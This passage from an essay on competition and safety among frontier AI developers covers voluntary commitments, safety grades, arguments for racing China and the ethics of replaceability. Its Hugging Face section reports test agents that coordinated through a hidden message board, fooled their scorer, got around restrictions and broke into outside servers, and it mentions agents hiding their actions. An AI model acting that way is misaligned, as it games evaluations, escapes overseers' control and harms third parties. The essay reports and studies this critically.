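| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None |
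| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 |

Google said its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so didn't need a separate document. In August 2025, sixty British members of parliament accused Google of breaking a commitment to openness about its testing.

Google said that it had tested Gemini before release, and writing up results for the public takes time, so a late document doesn't necessarily mean late testing. The delay still matters, because outsiders can't object to a weak test before release if they learn about it three weeks afterwards. One would expect such a delay if competition led companies to drop steps that customers won't miss, but slow legal review could also explain it.

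### Promises and grades

Companies have also made public promises that outsiders can check. In 2023 and 2024, 16 of them made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

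The scores probably understate what the companies do. A company might guard its weights well but not disclose how, because the details would help attackers. The scores are best read as a measure of how far the public can verify the companies' promises.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish policies for managing severe risks. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with such a policy. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve policies on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Low scores were to be expected, because the policies are a new kind of document and the standards come from mature industries, but AI may advance faster than its industry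 matures.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, grades companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek a D. Alibaba received a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent loss of control over very advanced AI.

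These companies are all in the same race, yet their grades differ considerably, so competition can't alone determine how careful they are. The leading companies also got better grades than those behind them. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model if a lead eases the pressure on a company, but there are simpler explanations. The leaders have more money and larger safety teams, and Anthropic's founders started the company because they cared about safety.

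### What happened at Hugging Face

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the best-documented case of a frontier developer losing control of its models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had disabled some safeguards to see the models' full abilities and meant each AI agent to work alone in a sealed environment.

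Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They organized joint projects to fool the software that scored them. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked, though they recognized this was outside their assignment.

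The agents broke into 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) points out that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

OpenAI's leaders understood the significance of the message board only after the attack, but some of the company's staff had seen signs of it weeks earlier. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report:

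| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team sees an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system and shuts it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests with new restrictions |
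| July 8 | Agents get around the restrictions and reach the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident |

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### Was haste to blame?

The most direct evidence of haste comes from a *New York Times* report of September 29, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in part in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. The *Times* had seen messages in which the employees raised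 their concerns, so the account is stronger than rumor, but it doesn't establish that the measures they wanted would have stopped the attack.

The dates also suggest that competition made OpenAI less careful. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal system, and the attack grew out of the restarted tests. If the company had waited until it understood the message board, the attack would probably not have happened. AISI, which has no product to launch, suspended its riskiest tests for weeks after its own incident in August.

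A rushed launch doesn't explain several of the facts as well. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't plan to release, so its own launch date can't have been the reason for hurrying. The staff who let the June test continue may have misjudged what they were seeing. OpenAI also reported that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). A laboratory in no hurry could have made the same mistake in designing its training.

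OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident mainly as a security problem and later concluded that models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. People who think they are dealing with a software flaw will fix it and carry on, which is roughly what OpenAI did on July 5 and 6. That looks more like a failure of understanding than of care, though people in a hurry are also less likely to ask whether they have understood a problem.

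Haste therefore seems to have made the incident more likely by weakening oversight and shortening the pause, but not to have been its only cause. Competition may or may not have caused the haste. A company can want to release a model on time because rivals are close, because it has promised investors revenue, or because its managers like to meet deadlines.

No outsider has investigated why OpenAI made these decisions. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, mainly studying what the agents did between July 7 and 13. The earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were outside the scope of their work. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the incident itself. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root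 causes of such failures.

### Evidence of care

Developers have become more careful in some respects while competing harder. Anthropic published the first frontier developer's written policy for catastrophic risks in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by the end of 2025. Companies have since weakened some of these policies, and California has required large developers to publish theirs since January 2026, so the number of policies no longer measures voluntary restraint. But companies adopted the first ones during fierce competition, before any law required them.

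Companies have sometimes held models back too. Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI postponed a model with freely downloadable weights in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and released it in August. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic also announced delays in November 2026.

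These delays show that developers sometimes hold back despite competition, but some of them also show how strong the competitive pressure is. Anthropic's restraint in 2022 didn't prevent a race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and Anthropic released Claude the following March. OpenAI delayed Astra only after its agents had attacked another company and the attack was publicly known. A company that stops after a public failure may be protecting its reputation. That concern does push companies towards safety, but it works best after the harm has been done.

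Rivals have also cooperated on finding dangers. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and a large amount of private information for a report METR issued in May 2026. According to The Decoder, METR's report describes 44 cases of AI agents knowingly doing things their users didn't want, and in some of them the agents tried to hide what they had done. A company that cared only about beating its rivals would have had little reason to take part, unless it thought a reputation for openness would help it more than the embarrassment would hurt it.

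### Why the cause is hard to isolate

To show that competition makes frontier developers less careful, a researcher would want to compare them with similar developers that face no competition, but there are none. Every company that trains the most capable models has rivals, and government institutes such as AISI test models but don't train the most capable ones.

Biologists who work out the shapes of proteins are a better comparison. *Race to the Bottom* (2025), by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, uses the public archive of these structures, which records objective measures of how well each one fits the experimental data. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and researchers finished their structures faster but less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. That difference makes it much more likely that competition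 itself lowered quality, rather than that the promising proteins were just harder to study.

The finding makes it more plausible that AI developers also hurry at the expense of quality. But a poor protein structure can be improved later, and it doesn't hurt the researcher who published it the way a disaster would hurt an AI company. Also, no one has an objective measure of how carefully a company tested a model. The number of days spent on testing is a bad substitute, as OpenAI's move to automated tests illustrates.

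Developers' care is hard to compare over time because models are becoming more capable. A model from 2023 couldn't have organized hundreds of copies of itself to attack a company, however carelessly its developer tested it. More frequent serious incidents could mean that developers are getting less careful, or that they are taking the same care with systems that need far more. Axios noted that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. All three companies face the same competition, but they also use similar technology, so their similar failures fit either explanation. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security alone won't prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

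The distinction matters less for policy than for blame. If competition keeps a developer from increasing its precautions as fast as its models become more dangerous, the public is less safe even if the developer has never cut a test. A fair measure of care would therefore compare a company's precautions with the danger of its current model instead of with its precautions last year. By that standard, OpenAI's monitoring in the spring of 2026 was inadequate, whatever the reason.

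The evidence is also skewed, because outsiders mostly learn what companies or their unhappy employees decide to reveal. OpenAI appears in this record far more often than any other developer. That may be because it has been more reckless, but it is also the most famous AI company, many of its former staff talk to reporters, and it let METR read over a thousand transcripts of its agents' misbehavior. A secretive company could behave worse and leave almost no record. Disclosure may also be declining. The average score on the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which academic researchers rate how much developers reveal about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had also changed some of their criteria.

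Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They say this concern influenced some of their decisions in drafting and redacting their own report, though they stand by its conclusions. Companies could remove much of the uncertainty about whether competition has made them less careful by giving an outside body dated records showing when each safety test began, what it found, who asked for more time and what reason the company gave for refusing. Researchers could then check whether testing got shorter in the weeks after a rival's release, and whether the companies under the most pressure shortened it most.

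## How do developers justify moving fast, and do the arguments hold?

OpenAI's executives reportedly cited the release schedule when employees complained about weak monitoring. In essays and interviews, the heads of frontier developers give weightier reasons for building a dangerous technology quickly. They say that a careful company has to be at the frontier to make AI safer, that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first, and that delay would cost lives that AI could save. Hassabis has also argued that a pause would let chips pile up and make the race worse when it resumed.

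A company could have good reasons to build frontier AI that don't justify building it as fast as possible.

### Staying at the frontier to make AI safer

The case for a company like Anthropic assumes that researchers need the most capable models to learn how to make them safe, and that other companies copy the good practices of a successful rival. If both are true, a careful developer can make everyone's AI safer by working at the frontier.

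Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they explain why safety research might depend on frontier models. Findings from weaker models may not hold for stronger ones, and a capable enough model could do safety research itself. An OpenAI team was planning to build such a model but never received the fifth of the company's computing power it had been promised.

Safety research needs capable models, which is a reason for a developer to keep up with the frontier but not to push it forward. Pushing it forward leaves less time to study each generation. If a stronger model arrives every six months instead of every twelve, researchers have half as long with each one before a more dangerous one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests, which help only if the developer can stop when a test finds a problem, and a developer in a race is less able to stop.

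This objection could weaken if AI did most of the safety research, because a fast developer might then fit a year's work into a month. The developer would have to assign its AI to that work, though, and in the week that Anthropic sampled in July, only 12% of the compute for AI-led research went to safety. People outside the companies can do useful work too. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment without building a frontier model, although they needed access to one that OpenAI had built.

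Amodei puts more weight on companies copying one another, and his evidence comes from recruiting. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This is plausible, because good AI researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But Amodei doesn't name a practice or a company, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Anthropic's written safety policy of 2023 is better evidence, since eleven other companies had such policies by the end of 2025, though governments had also pressed for them. Anthropic presumably also influenced its rivals when it dropped its pledge not to train models without guaranteed safety measures, since they then had less reason to make such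 a pledge themselves.

Amodei admits that although a leading company has more influence over its rivals, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and he thinks the company's record vindicates this strategy. Checking that would require comparing how much safer Anthropic made its rivals with how much sooner it made dangerous models arrive, and nobody has measured either.

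Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much risk an extra competitor might add. Going from two labs to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, so a third lab that joined for the sake of safety would have to remove 22 percentage points of risk to make up for its presence. Gan assumes the third lab is no more careful than the others, which Anthropic would dispute.

OpenAI also began partly as a safety project. In 2015 Hassabis let Elon Musk host a private meeting about overseeing AI, hoping to lock in a potential rival. After the presentations, Musk teamed up with Sam Altman to found a competitor, according to *williamkiely's shortform*, a series of LessWrong forum posts. People who worry about AI have therefore added at least two companies to the race, each on the theory that it would be more responsible than its existing competitors.

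Amodei also says that a race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. A developer that accepted this could stay slightly behind the frontier, where it would have less influence but also do less to speed up its rivals.

### Keeping authoritarian states from getting there first

Amodei writes, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," and Altman has made the same case. Politicians put it more bluntly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

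Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum break the argument down into four premises:

1. It is possible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while rivals don't will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing to build AGI, or probably will.

The conclusion is that a country, usually the United States, should build AGI as fast as it can.

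Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept all four premises and argue that racing would still be a mistake. They list five ways that AI could cause a catastrophe. A misaligned system could take over, or someone could misuse an obedient one. A rival could start a war to stop AI from being completed. Rapid change could break down one institution after another, or competition could lead people to gradually hand over power to machines. Alignment research alone prevents only the first of these. If each of the five had an independent 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 14%, and perfect alignment would lower it only to 11%.

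They then question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. A country whose AI is at level 30 on some scale might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. A large lead is also hard to keep, because rivals can steal the model or sabotage the data center. Recursive self-improvement could widen the lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own system.

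Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the premises of the argument for moving fast undermine it. Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. If it would let its owner overpower any military, a rival state has a strong reason to stop it from being finished. If the rival's spies can steal the system, the leader gains no lasting advantage. If they can't, the rival may attack the data centers while it still can.

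A system that can defeat every army would also be a greater danger to the country that built it. Losing control of it would be fatal. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people giving it orders could use it to seize power, so an American victory might not save democracy.

Katzke and Futerman concede that a frightened government might still choose to build superintelligence. In their example, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, building looks better because it carries a 10% chance of disaster rather than 20%.

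The answer changes if the other dangers are counted. Suppose building the system also carried a 5% chance of war and a 10% chance that somebody used it to seize power at home. The chance of avoiding all three disasters would be 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or 77%, leaving a 23% chance of disaster. Even without those added dangers, an agreement that brought the chance of China building the system below 10% would reverse the answer. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and that verification could let both hold back.

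Their example also treats Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed the fear that an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, made a similar point in a 2018 email to Musk that williamkiely quotes: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

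None of this settles what to do about a rival that will race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, because they think no government is certain to race and that American restraint would make China less likely to race. A LessWrong essay, *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, grants that carefully chosen numbers can justify racing without coordination. But it calls the argument sloppy and says racers show too little regret. It also says that people who expect AI to bring gradual economic and military gains, without a decisive advantage, may see even more reason to race.

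Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count doubts about a decisive advantage as a reason against racing, but those doubts also pose a problem for their argument. If AI brought only steady gains, a rival would have less reason to start a war over it, and hurrying would look more like ordinary industrial competition. The case against hurrying would then depend almost entirely on how likely developers are to lose control of what they build.

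### Is China close behind?

The argument for speed also depends on a rival being close enough to win if a developer slows down. Chinese models are at most about a year behind the best American ones, but China is much further behind in computing power.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate the computing power of Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat the buildings could shed, and from that estimated that the site could hold the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, but Cottier and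 Bye found none close to Colossus 2, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

Chip production shows a similar gap, which matters because a single pair of buildings could be unrepresentative. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, each about a seventh as powerful, for roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power. American export controls keep China from buying the machines that make the densest chips, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

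Other evidence suggests that the gap in computing power between China and the United States is smaller. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the computing power that China rents from foreign clouds at about a million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's amount is about twelve times the computing power of Horinger and nearly that of Colossus 2, but it is spread among many users, and the foreign owners could cut it off. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in China and 56 in the United States. That gap is much smaller, but a gigawatt provides less computing when the chips are less efficient. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that China's huge expansion of its electricity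 supply could help narrow the gap further.

Chinese developers probably keep up despite having so few chips partly by copying. They can read American research, train their models on the answers of American ones, and perhaps steal weights. To the extent that they rely on copying, faster American progress speeds up China as well, and an American company that wants to stay ahead would gain more from improving its security than from moving faster. If Chinese developers rely mainly on their own research, a one-year American slowdown could let them catch up. They would still struggle to take a clear lead with so much less compute, especially once AI does most of the research and progress depends on how many copies of its models a company can run.

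On this evidence, the United States could probably slow down somewhat without China winning, but it would be rash to assume the same of a long halt that China didn't join. Amodei takes a similar position. He wants American companies to slow down while the government keeps its export controls and seeks an agreement with China.

### Is China racing at all?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues that the usual story of a race with China also gets China's aims wrong. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke wrote that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that most of their influential advisers doubted it was imminent. China's policy was to spread existing AI through the economy. American companies, they wrote, were racing one another to AGI, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification".

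Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on later work by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, adds that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions general AI only cautiously, as something to explore. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require.

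Government documents are weak evidence about secret plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Beijing could change its policy quickly. But Katzke and Futerman think a project of this size would be hard to hide, since rivals can watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers. As late as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

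Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because it could be self-fulfilling. If American leaders announce that they are racing for dominance, Chinese leaders have a reason to start racing too. In 2025 the American government declared such a race at the start of an AI plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

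Many people are building AI very fast, but AI Impacts, a research group, also points out that this doesn't show that speed is their best move, even selfishly. This matters because people who believe in the race use it to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down.

The fear of authoritarian AI is still reasonable, and it is a good reason for democracies to keep capable developers, protect their models and restrict the sale of advanced chips. But it justifies moving at full speed only if the race is close, which the evidence on computing power doesn't support, and if China is moving as fast as it can, which nobody has shown.

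### Lives that a delay would cost

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, more people will die of diseases it would have cured with each year of delay, so developers have a reason to hurry. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

The usual objection is that a catastrophe would kill far more people than a delay. Whether that is decisive depends on how much safer the delay would make AI. About 62 million people die each year, out of about 8.2 billion. Suppose that AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 31 million lives, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. The delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

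31 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.38 percentage points

This counts only people alive now. A catastrophe would also prevent future people from being born. If a hundred people would be born later for each person alive today, the loss is 101 times as large, and the reduction in risk needed to justify the delay is 101 times smaller.

| Whose lives count | Lives lost in a catastrophe | Reduction in risk that justifies a year's delay |
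|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8.2 billion | 0.38 points, or 1 in 260 |
| People alive now and 820 billion future people | 828 billion | 0.004 points, or 1 in 27,000 |

Philosophers disagree about whether failing to create future people is a loss, but the required reduction is small even if future people are not counted. If AI would prevent every death instead of half, the required reduction would be 0.76 percentage points. Counting improvements in quality of life increases it. If AI made each year 20% better and people had forty years left on average, a year's delay would make them lose 0.2/40 of what they had to look forward to, which adds another 0.5 percentage points.

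So a year's delay would benefit people alive today, on balance, if it reduced the risk by roughly one percentage point, and perhaps by much less. Whether it would do so depends on the size of the danger and on what researchers do with the time. If a year of work removed a tenth of the risk, the delay would be worthwhile on the 0.38-point figure as long as the total risk was above 3.8%. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% to 10% is above that. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should prefer speed, unless they also count future people. If researchers learned nothing during the delay, 31 million lives would be lost for no benefit.

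The calculation also shows when to stop waiting. The first year of extra safety research may remove a lot of risk and the tenth very little. Once another year would reduce the risk by less than the amount needed to justify the delay, people alive now would do better to go ahead.

People's stakes in the pace of AI development differ with age. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, so on purely selfish grounds they might want a one-year delay only if it cut the risk from AI by about five percentage points. For a 30-year-old, whose chance of dying is around 0.1%, a cut of a tenth of a point would be enough. Two people of different ages could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about how fast to develop it.

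Delaying frontier AI development by a year may delay cures by less than a year. Rendall and colleagues note the skeptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production, and new drugs must also go through trials. Specialized systems such as AlphaFold can help biologists in the meantime without being able to run a cyberattack.

Amodei cites the benefits of AI as a reason not to stop developing it, and he now wants to slow down. These positions are consistent because he expects the extra time to make AI much safer, and a severe enough failure would prevent the benefits, including medical cures.

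### Chips that pile up

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all declined to sign. Hassabis gave his reasons to his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, who reports them in chapter 18 of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), in a passage that williamkiely transcribed.

He objected partly on practical grounds. Only the signatories would have stopped, nobody would have monitored them, and a pause needs the whole world to take part, including China. He also argued that a pause could make things worse. If the world stopped developing AI for ten years while chips and data centers kept improving, a gifted programmer in a garage would have a home computer as powerful as a data center when the ban ended. "The race condition would be insane at that point," he said. Today there are at least only a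 few leading developers, and they know one another.

One argument for moving fast is that developers should keep going while there are still few competitors. On this view, a pause would stop AI research but not chip-making, and the additional chips would lead to more competitors and faster progress afterwards.

His garage programmer is an exaggeration. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years. A model that takes 25,000 chips to train today would then take about 800, which is within reach of many companies but not of a hobbyist. Better training methods could put it within a hobbyist's reach, but only if researchers kept developing them during the ban. The letter asked for six months, in which the computing power a dollar buys would grow by only about 19%.

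The effect on the leading companies is a better reason for concern. In Gan's model, if they stopped capability research for six months at the start of the takeoff but kept buying chips, they would resume with twice the compute and do research about 1.4 times as fast. They would then finish the takeoff in about 14 months instead of 18, so the six-month pause would delay its end by less than two and a half months. The most dangerous stretch would also pass faster, leaving less time to react to problems.

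That is a serious objection to a short pause that ends all at once. It is much weaker against a speed limit that stays in force, because the extra chips then can't go into capability research. Governments could also limit the chips themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders has cited the 2023 letter in support of a ban on new data centers. The letter didn't ask for one, as williamkiely points out, but a ban would slow the buildup that worried Hassabis.

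Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the same fact and reach a different conclusion. They consider a world in which countries deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They expect this to slow AI only temporarily, since chips and algorithms would keep improving, but they think the delay could be valuable if people used it to develop better safeguards. Hassabis asked how a pause would advance safety. That depends on whether researchers can learn enough from existing models during the pause.

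His remark about the small number of developers also supports slowing down. If restraint is easier while a few people who know one another control the frontier, and chips will eventually let many more people in, then now is a good time to agree on a slower pace. In January 2026, Hassabis gave conditional support for a pause, which suggests that he has moved toward this view.

### Companies with money at stake

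The people who make these arguments stand to gain a great deal if others believe them. That is a reason to check the premises that outsiders find hardest to verify, though the arguments may still be right.

The claim that China is racing to build AGI most needs this kind of checking. According to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. One proposal was for looser copyright rules for training data, which would save OpenAI money whether or not China was racing.

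In 2018, Brockman wrote that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. In August 2025, he helped launch a political fund that opposes policies it says would help China gain the lead in AI. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, since Chinese models had improved enormously in between, but OpenAI had also become far more valuable, which may have influenced him.

One way to test a company's argument is to see whether the company acts on it when doing so costs money. A company that truly feared Chinese superintelligence would want to keep the best chips out of China. Nvidia, which sells those chips, has called export controls misguided, and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has lobbied against tightening them. Anthropic supports the controls, which fits Amodei's stated fears, but the controls also hold back his Chinese competitors. Critics of the race story have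 interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

Anthropic's call for a slowdown deserves the same scrutiny as the older arguments for speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It was also preparing to sell shares and reportedly telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. A leader can benefit from a rule that makes catching up harder. But Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Altman and Musk both welcomed the proposal within days. They would have been the first to lose from a rule designed to keep Anthropic ahead.

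## Does it excuse a developer that someone else would do it anyway?

Most of the reasons developers give for quickly building a dangerous technology assume that if one company didn't build it, another would. This is the replaceability argument, the claim that doing something harmful matters little because someone else would have done it anyway. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind modern neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have.

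The excuse fails if nobody else would have done quite the same thing at the same time. Philosophers have mostly asked the harder question of whether the act could still be wrong if someone else were certain to do it.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, but George opposes such research. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist without such scruples who would advance the research faster.

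Consequentialists judge an act only by its results. Utilitarians, who measure results by happiness, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong and traced it to the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, it doesn't matter whether the harm comes from George's work or another chemist's, so George should take the job because the other man would do it more zealously. George would have to treat a conviction he has built his life around as one preference among many, which Williams called an attack on his integrity.

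Williams didn't think that integrity always outweighs consequences. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty people, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots one. Williams thought that Jim probably should, though he denied that this was obvious. He also thought that if Jim refused and the captain said Jim had left him no alternative, the captain would be lying. AI developers should be careful about saying that rivals leave them no alternative, because a company still decides whether to continue even when rivals make it expensive to stop.

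A careful developer's position is more like George's than Jim's. The developer would probably compare itself to Jim, since it says it is accepting a smaller danger to prevent a larger one. But Jim knows how many people will die either way, and the prisoners are begging him to accept. A developer has only its own estimate of how much safer its presence makes the race, and most of the people it endangers never asked it to join.

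Williams's argument applies better to a researcher deciding whether to work for an AI company than to the company itself, because a researcher can build a life around a conviction. A company that appeals to its integrity is mostly describing its policies or its founders.

### Counting all the consequences

Jonathan Glover defended the consequentialist side in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He thought that people who avoid doing wrong themselves, even when others suffer as a result, care too much about their own virtue. He illustrated this with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling an old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her to escape too, she kicks them away, saying the onion is hers, and it breaks.

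Even so, Glover thought that a scientist usually has good reasons to refuse a weapons job, because the choice affects more than who fills the post. The scientist could look for more useful work, which the person who takes the job instead might never have done. Refusing on principle can influence colleagues a little, and it lets the scientist campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job planning to work slowly has to deceive an employer every day, and may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of life. Glover conceded that these reasons aren't always enough, and that a little-known scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job.

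People often answer the replaceability argument by asking what would happen if everyone reasoned that way. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, found this question less helpful than it sounds, because the answer depends on how one describes the act. If the act is taking a weapons job that an equally able colleague would otherwise have taken, every biologist could do it and nothing would change. Ignoring what others will actually do can also be disastrous. A country that disarmed because it would be best if all countries did might be destroyed.

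Glover was much less forgiving of people who say their contribution is too small to matter. He imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, people are responsible for their fraction of it, so each bandit has still stolen a lunch's worth of beans.

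The same arithmetic applies to AI researchers. Suppose 1,000 of them together bring very powerful AI forward by a year, or less than nine hours each, and that others would have used that year to reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8.2 billion people alive, losing the year means 82 million more deaths on average, or 82,000 per researcher. AI might also save 31 million lives by arriving a year earlier, or 31,000 per researcher, which leaves a net loss of 51,000 lives each. Other assumptions could turn the loss into a gain, but nine hours is enough to matter.

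### Harming people together

Consequentialists have more trouble when one person's act really makes no difference. Kagan (2011) points out that such cases look like a problem even from a consequentialist point of view.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), counted an act as harmful only if it leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. He imagined two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him. Neither gunman leaves the victim worse off, given what the other does, so neither seems to have done wrong. Parfit thought this absurd. He proposed that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. The people who together cause the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently.

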